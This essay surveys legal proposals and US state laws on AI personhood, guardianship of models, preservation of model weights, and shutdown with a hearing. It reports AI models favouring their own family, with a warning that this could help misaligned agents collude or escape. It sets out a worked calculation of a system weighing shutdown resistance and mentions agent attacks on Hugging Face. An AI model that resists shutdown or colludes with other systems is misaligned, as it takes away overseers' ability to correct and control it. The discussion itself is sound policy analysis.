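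Users depend less on the model's profits, but they want things from it. A man who loves a chatbot may want it kept running forever and never allowed to refuse him. A guardian would also need to restrain some users. Harkness (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* that in October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. That rule applies to customers and leaves the company free to train and test its models as it likes.

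*What AI companies can learn from the Oversight Board*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, sets out conditions for outside oversight of AI companies that would also suit a guardian. The overseers should be able to make decisions that bind the company, have funding it cannot take back, and choose their own members. A charity could choose its members, but it couldn't bind the company and might lose access if the company disliked its reports. A public office could have binding powers and income from a levy. A levy already pays for Victoria's environmental water body. But the office would still be exposed to pressure from a government that wanted its country's AI companies to grow faster.

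A next friend is the most independent representative in a single dispute, because the judge can check for conflicts and order the company to hand over evidence. But outsiders rarely learn that a company plans to retrain or delete a model, whereas the worshipper who sued for the idol in Kanpur could see that its manager had sold the house. The law would also have to give the model a claim to bring.

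One candidate is another AI system, which could read millions of transcripts. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treated other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. Loyalty is useful in an advocate, but Cassel and colleagues warn that such regard could also make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate, and a court would not want a representative to help a dangerous system escape.

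### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model at retirement and record its preferences, but has not promised to act on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this goes beyond anything he has seen at other AI labs.

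Anthropic has done more for Opus 3 than it promised. Paying users can still talk to the model, and the company said it would publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review each essay and can veto it, though they say they will rarely veto one and will not edit the text.

None of this makes Anthropic a guardian, because a guardian owes a duty that someone can enforce. If Anthropic deleted a model's weights, no court would hear a complaint on the model's behalf. The company could also change its mind. According to Just Security, in February 2026 it removed the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Competition could similarly push the company to drop a promise about old models if keeping it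 became expensive.

Anthropic's promise is also weakest if the company fails, because a bankruptcy court could sell the weights and the policy would not automatically bind the buyer. A guardian with legal authority could at least object to the sale or ask the court to attach conditions.

No outside body appears to have legal authority to speak for an AI model. Anthropic has an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic (2026) describes as helping the company achieve its public benefit mission. The trustees might take an interest in how the company treats its models, but they are not appointed to represent the models.

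### A shutdown with a hearing

Several prominent figures in AI oppose rights for AI systems because they want people to be able to switch the systems off. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made this objection in an interview. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, from the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, quotes the interview and disputes the objection. Alexander and Simon, who both work at the laboratory, answer it in detail. They assume that a future system has qualified as a natural person, since the state can already dissolve a juridical person.

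The argument depends on the difference between switching a system off and destroying it. Under this proposal, an AI person would have a right to continued existence, which would protect it from permanent deletion. A pause that preserved its weights and current state would not violate that right. It would restrict the system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a patient's, and courts allow such restrictions when they are necessary and the procedure is fair. The pause might be gentler than quarantine, since a suspended system would experience nothing and would not age.

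A monitoring AI would suspend a system before any hearing if the system met published criteria for danger. The monitor would have no rights of its own, and might be the "Scientist AI" that Bengio's organisation is developing. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the suspended system. The system couldn't attend, so an agent it had chosen in advance, or one appointed by the board if it had chosen nobody, would speak for it. If the board kept the system off, the government would have to justify the suspension again at regular reviews. Alexander and Simon accept that without these reviews, a temporary suspension could become deletion in practice. By that standard, someone would also need to review whether Anthropic's stored models should ever run again.

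American law has a test for how much procedure is needed for a decision to be fair. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. It allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Reversibly shutting down an AI system before a full hearing, in order to prevent deaths, would seem easier to justify.

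Alexander and Simon also think rights could make a shutdown easier to carry out. For example, a system might value its survival at 100 points and have a 10% chance of successfully resisting shutdown. If shutdown means deletion, resisting is worth 10 points to the system and giving in is worth nothing. Expecting a 90% chance of being switched back on raises the value of giving in to 90. These numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the system believes the guarantee that it can be switched back on.

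The proposal is stronger on the brief emergency pause than on what should happen afterward. Alexander and Simon suggest retraining as the equivalent of compulsory psychiatric treatment, and admit that it would be controversial. Retraining changes the weights, so the resumed system might not be the one the right was meant to protect. Keeping an unmodified copy would leave two candidates for what they call a "single, unified identity".

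The number of agents would also be a problem. If the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had each been entitled to a hearing, one board deciding four cases a day would have needed 175 working days. The board could hear them together, but it would then be hard to distinguish the agents that led the attack from those that had done very little.

Even limited rights might therefore slow down safety work. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that partial legal protections would hamper shutdown, testing, confinement and forced modification, while still giving the systems much less than they would deserve if they were our equals. Alexander and Simon answer the worry about shutdown better than the others. Developers test and modify models constantly, and a hearing before each change would be a much heavier burden than a hearing after an emergency.

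### "The Rights Monster"

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argue that almost any rights for AI systems would end up disempowering humans. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, a summary of their paper, Hoel (2026) says that rights are meant to free their holder from control, so giving them to AI systems means giving up control. AI systems can also be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

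Few people propose votes for AI systems, so Hoel and Aguirre's argument depends on small rights leading to larger ones. They expect this because people readily see AI systems as human and the systems can argue fluently for themselves. Companies have neither advantage, yet they have accumulated many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI system that ran a company could use all of those rights. Hoel and Aguirre would instead require human control of AI systems, register them, and make their decisions readable in court. They would also have developers choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying the systems rights would wrong nobody.

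The example of the Whanganui River partly answers this concern, because legal personality has not given the river a vote, or even a veto over who takes its water. A legislature could similarly give an AI system's guardian only the right to see a developer's records and ask for a hearing. Unlike the river, however, an AI system could argue that its guardian should have more power. The comparison also works better for limited statutory rights than for Alexander and Simon's natural persons, whose basic rights no legislature could take back.

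Salib and Goldstein's case for property and contract rights suggests a different reply, that refusing a capable system all rights could leave it with nothing to lose. Hoel and Aguirre would presumably answer that we should avoid building such a system or keep it under control. That is safer if it works, but it doesn't address what to do about a system that somebody else has already built and cannot control.

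Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) similarly warn in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that robot rights could shield companies from accountability.

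Companies already try to distance themselves from their chatbots. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI tried to get a Florida lawsuit dismissed after a teenager's suicide by arguing that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the apology appeared under Grok's own name.

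Appointing a guardian for an AI system need not shield its developer from liability. A child's guardian doesn't take over the liability of a hospital that injures the child, and a statute could set the same rule for AI. The greater risk is that the developer becomes the guardian. Alexander and Simon base part of their proposed right to continued existence on the human right to privacy. A developer that represented its own model could cite the model's privacy when a regulator asked for the logs.

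## US state laws on legal status for rivers and AI systems

Four US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, and three of those laws also deny it to rivers. These laws would rule out some of the guardians scholars have proposed. They would not necessarily stop a court from seizing an AI agent's assets, because a court can seize a thing without treating it as a person.

### Four laws and their wording

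Idaho acted first, in 2022. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", but companies and municipalities keep their existing status. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the first draft lacked both that exception and the word "nonhuman". Because humans are animals, the draft, read literally, would have denied them personhood. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, returned with a corrected version within a week.

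North Dakota's 2023 bill originally denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as to AI and nature. Legislators replaced the ban with a definition of "person" for interpreting the state's other statutes. The definition leaves out AI and nature, but as Liebman notes, it doesn't forbid anyone to grant them personhood.

Utah's law, passed in 2024, is the strictest. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) prohibits public bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for anything in eleven categories, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The ban applies to courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature.

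Tennessee followed in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Its law concerns only machines and software.

| State | Year | What the law does | Does it cover rivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood | Yes |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | Yes |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids granting or recognising personhood | Yes |
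| Tennessee | 2026 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines out of the definition of "person" | No |

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, AI Frontiers, 2026) counts bills in 12 states between 2022 and September 2026, including these four. No other state appears to have enacted one by early December.

Oklahoma's House passed a bill on the legal status of AI systems by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. The bill had not become law when the legislature finished its session in May, so supporters would have to start again in 2027. The same is true of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, which would have declared AI systems "non-sentient entities" and stopped them from marrying.

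*Ohio House Bill 469* could still pass, because the state's legislature sits until the end of December. It defines AI as any system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including by rules-based logic, which would cover an ordinary chess program. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is a Democrat, whereas Republicans sponsored the Idaho, Utah and Tennessee laws.

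### A river in Everett and a bill in Olympia

In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to outlaw legal status for a long list of nonhuman things. Rost reports that Abell called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda".

Abell's list included AI, along with atmospheric gases and weather. Rost found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had the same eleven categories and definitions as Utah's law. A local dispute over a river could therefore have settled the status of AI systems throughout Washington, mainly because the drafters had copied another state's list. The Washington bill has not become law.

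Laws and rulings that don't mention AI can also stop a city from giving a river rights. Liebman notes that a federal court struck down a measure in Toledo, Ohio, in 2020. The same year, Florida barred its local governments from granting rights to nature, after residents of Orange County sought them for two rivers.

### Why legislators want the bans

Nichols told Idaho legislators that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. She also said farmers feared animal personhood would interfere with their businesses. When a colleague asked whether any such effort existed in Idaho, she said there was none and that the bill was "proactive".

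Citing examples from elsewhere, she said that a tree in Georgia had personhood status, that an orangutan had brought its personhood to Florida, and that robots in a brothel planned for Houston, Texas, were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found all three examples misleading. No court had ruled on the tree's status, an Argentine appeal court had already cancelled the orangutan's, and there was no sign that anybody in Houston had discussed rights for the robots.

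Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, objected to environmentalists using personhood "as a weapon". Campaigners for the Great Salt Lake opposed the bill because they hoped legal status would help restore water to the lake. One of them cited a Utah State University survey in which 60% of residents supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake.

Religious belief matters to several sponsors. Nichols wrote to the law professor Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator", according to Kalantry (2025), *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, has cited the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. These beliefs don't depend on what AI systems can do, so evidence about the systems' abilities or experiences is unlikely to change these sponsors' minds.

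The newer bills focus more on blame. Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said he wanted to ensure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Camuel's bill would stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. In Tennessee, the sponsors cited robot chief executives, chatbots on ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

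A ban on AI personhood only partly stops companies from shifting blame to their software. A company sued for negligence can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its software did, even if the software is not a legal person. California's law deals with the problem more directly by stopping defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

Kalantry gives a better reason to refuse personhood. If an AI system were a legal person like a company, its developer might not be liable for its debts, and victims might have to sue a system with very little money. Courts seldom hold owners liable for a company's debts, so Kalantry doubts that they would often let victims recover money from the developer. A legislature could avoid this by keeping developers fully liable in the statute that created the new status, but victims would then depend on the legislature drafting that provision well.

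### The lawsuit in Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah on 29 January 2025. Brooks had cited the group's case for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a reason for his bill. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) accepted that a legislature can change the law, but argued that Utah's legislature had tried to "mandate legal conclusions" and had taken over the courts' role in developing the common law case by case.

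The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group had no standing and wanted the court to make policy. The group answered that it was asking the court to rule only on whether the legislature could stop judges from considering whether any animal had rights, not on that question itself (Davis, 2025, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*).

On 8 May 2025 the trial court dismissed the case as non-justiciable, meaning not a dispute it could decide, so it did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. Rost described the case as pending in 2026, but Liebman cites the dismissal order by date. Anyone challenging the law on behalf of an AI system would probably find it even harder to establish standing, because under the law the system has no rights to assert.

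### Whether the bans are premature

Alexander and Caviola agree that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons. They accept that the bans change little for now, since no American court treats an AI system as a legal person. But like Salib and Goldstein, they think a future agent with something to lose might have a reason to obey the law, and they add that it wouldn't need to be conscious.

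They would prefer narrower bans on whatever legislators most fear, such as AI systems voting or marrying people. A ban on voting would stop copied agents from outvoting humans but leave open whether an agent could ever hold a deposit or sign a contract.

They also warn that legislators may find a broad ban hard to reverse. That is possible, but a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, and Idaho's is only two sentences long. Rost goes too far in saying these laws close the question permanently. The political obstacle to repeal is more serious than the legal one, because AI systems cannot vote and few legislators would gain much by defending them.

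Rost proposes a ten-year sunset clause that would end a ban on AI personhood unless legislators renewed it. A finding by a body such as the National Academies that the science had changed could force an earlier review. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Given those figures, such a ban might be sensible policy today, but a statute declaring that AI systems are not conscious would have a fair chance of being wrong.

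Rost also fears that officials will treat the question as closed. In 1996, Congress barred federal health researchers from promoting gun control. The law didn't forbid research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because these states don't fund most research on AI consciousness and their laws don't mention funding.

Liebman objects that the bans are inconsistent because the law already treats companies, municipalities and ships as persons. This refutes Brooks's claim that personhood simply means being human, but it doesn't defeat the bans, because a legislature can reasonably decide that companies are useful as legal persons and AI systems are not. Liebman is more persuasive in criticising judges who refuse to consider nonhuman personhood on the grounds that legislatures are better placed to do so. Idaho's legislators, for instance,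 heard three misleading examples and voted for the bill by large majorities.

### Seizure and guardianship under the bans

No court appears to have decided whether these laws affect the seizure of an AI system, but on their wording they should not. Idaho and Utah let the state bring forfeiture cases against cars and cash, and in 1995 an Idaho appeals court decided one in which the defendant was a Geo Metro. Cars are inanimate objects, so the same laws deny them personhood. If suing a thing made it a person, both legislatures would have abolished many of their states' forfeiture cases without saying so.

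Some supporters of the bans would presumably accept this. The Idaho Freedom Foundation defended Idaho's bill as protecting the right to own and control technology, and a court can take what someone owns to pay a debt.

A lien for victims would need more careful drafting in Utah, where the statute defines legal personhood as "legal rights and obligations". Suppose a new law let the drug company claim the $40,000 wallet of the agent that ruined its vaccines. If the law made the agent itself the debtor, as the personification theory does with a ship, an opponent could argue that the court was recognising an AI system's obligation. The property reading of the maritime lien is a safer model because it would treat the wallet as security for the loss, and the agent would not have to owe anything.

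The bans would be a serious obstacle to a guardian. The Whanganui's guardians exercise rights that belong to the river, and a Utah court can't recognise such rights in a river or an AI system. A next friend would have no claim to bring, for the same reason. Norm Thurston, a Utah legislator who supported the bill, named guardianship as one of the problems that personhood would create. Idaho doesn't define personhood, but its ban is in a chapter on the parties to lawsuits, which suggests it was at least meant to keep AI systems from suing.

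| Arrangement | Would Idaho's or Utah's law block it? |
|---|---|
| The state forfeits an agent's wallet | No |
| A victim enforces a lien on the wallet | Probably not, if the law treats the wallet as security |
| A court orders a company to stop or delete a model | No, because the order binds the company |
| An agent owns the bond that pays its victims | Yes, but its operator or a trustee could own the bond instead |
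| A guardian sues to enforce the agent's own rights | Yes |
| An official enforces welfare rules against a developer | No |

The last arrangement would work like animal welfare law. A charity could also buy or receive a copy of a model's weights and promise to preserve them. The charity would be the legal person, and could sue over damage to its own copy but would have no say over the developer's copies.

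North Dakota's and Tennessee's laws only define a word, so a later statute could create a guardian for AI systems and give that guardian specific powers. Utah's legislature could do so too, since one legislature can't ordinarily bind the next, but it would have to make an exception to the state's ban.

### A company run by an AI agent

Alexander and Caviola point out that the four laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. An agent could then use the company's property and contracts without having legal status of its own.

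In 2025 the legislature of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, asked the state's AI commission to design a "sandbox", a supervised trial with relaxed rules, for AI agents. This is well short of creating a new kind of company. Delaware's corporation law still requires every director to be a human being, but under its more flexible law on limited liability companies, the owners of such a company could agree that it must follow an AI agent's decisions.

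The company would pay its own debts. If it had $40,000 and its agent caused a $2 million loss, the owners would normally lose only what they had invested, unless they had done something wrong themselves or a court disregarded the company's separate legal status. A new type of company for agents would leave victims no better off unless Delaware also required insurance or made a developer or owner liable.

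Victims would at least have a defendant they could serve, because every Delaware company must keep a registered agent in the state to receive lawsuits. Delaware's rules also make it harder for a company to outlast its owners. When the last owner of a limited liability company dies, the company normally dissolves unless the owner's representative agrees within 90 days to continue it. A dissolving company must provide for its creditors before distributing what is left.

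Idaho and Utah would probably treat a company run by an AI agent as a legal person, since their bans on legal personhood apply to AI systems and not to companies that use them. According to Alexander and Caviola, some of the newer bills would stop AI systems from holding corporate office. But American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company is registered when deciding who may run it, so a ban in Ohio might not stop an AI agent from running a Delaware company that does business in Ohio.
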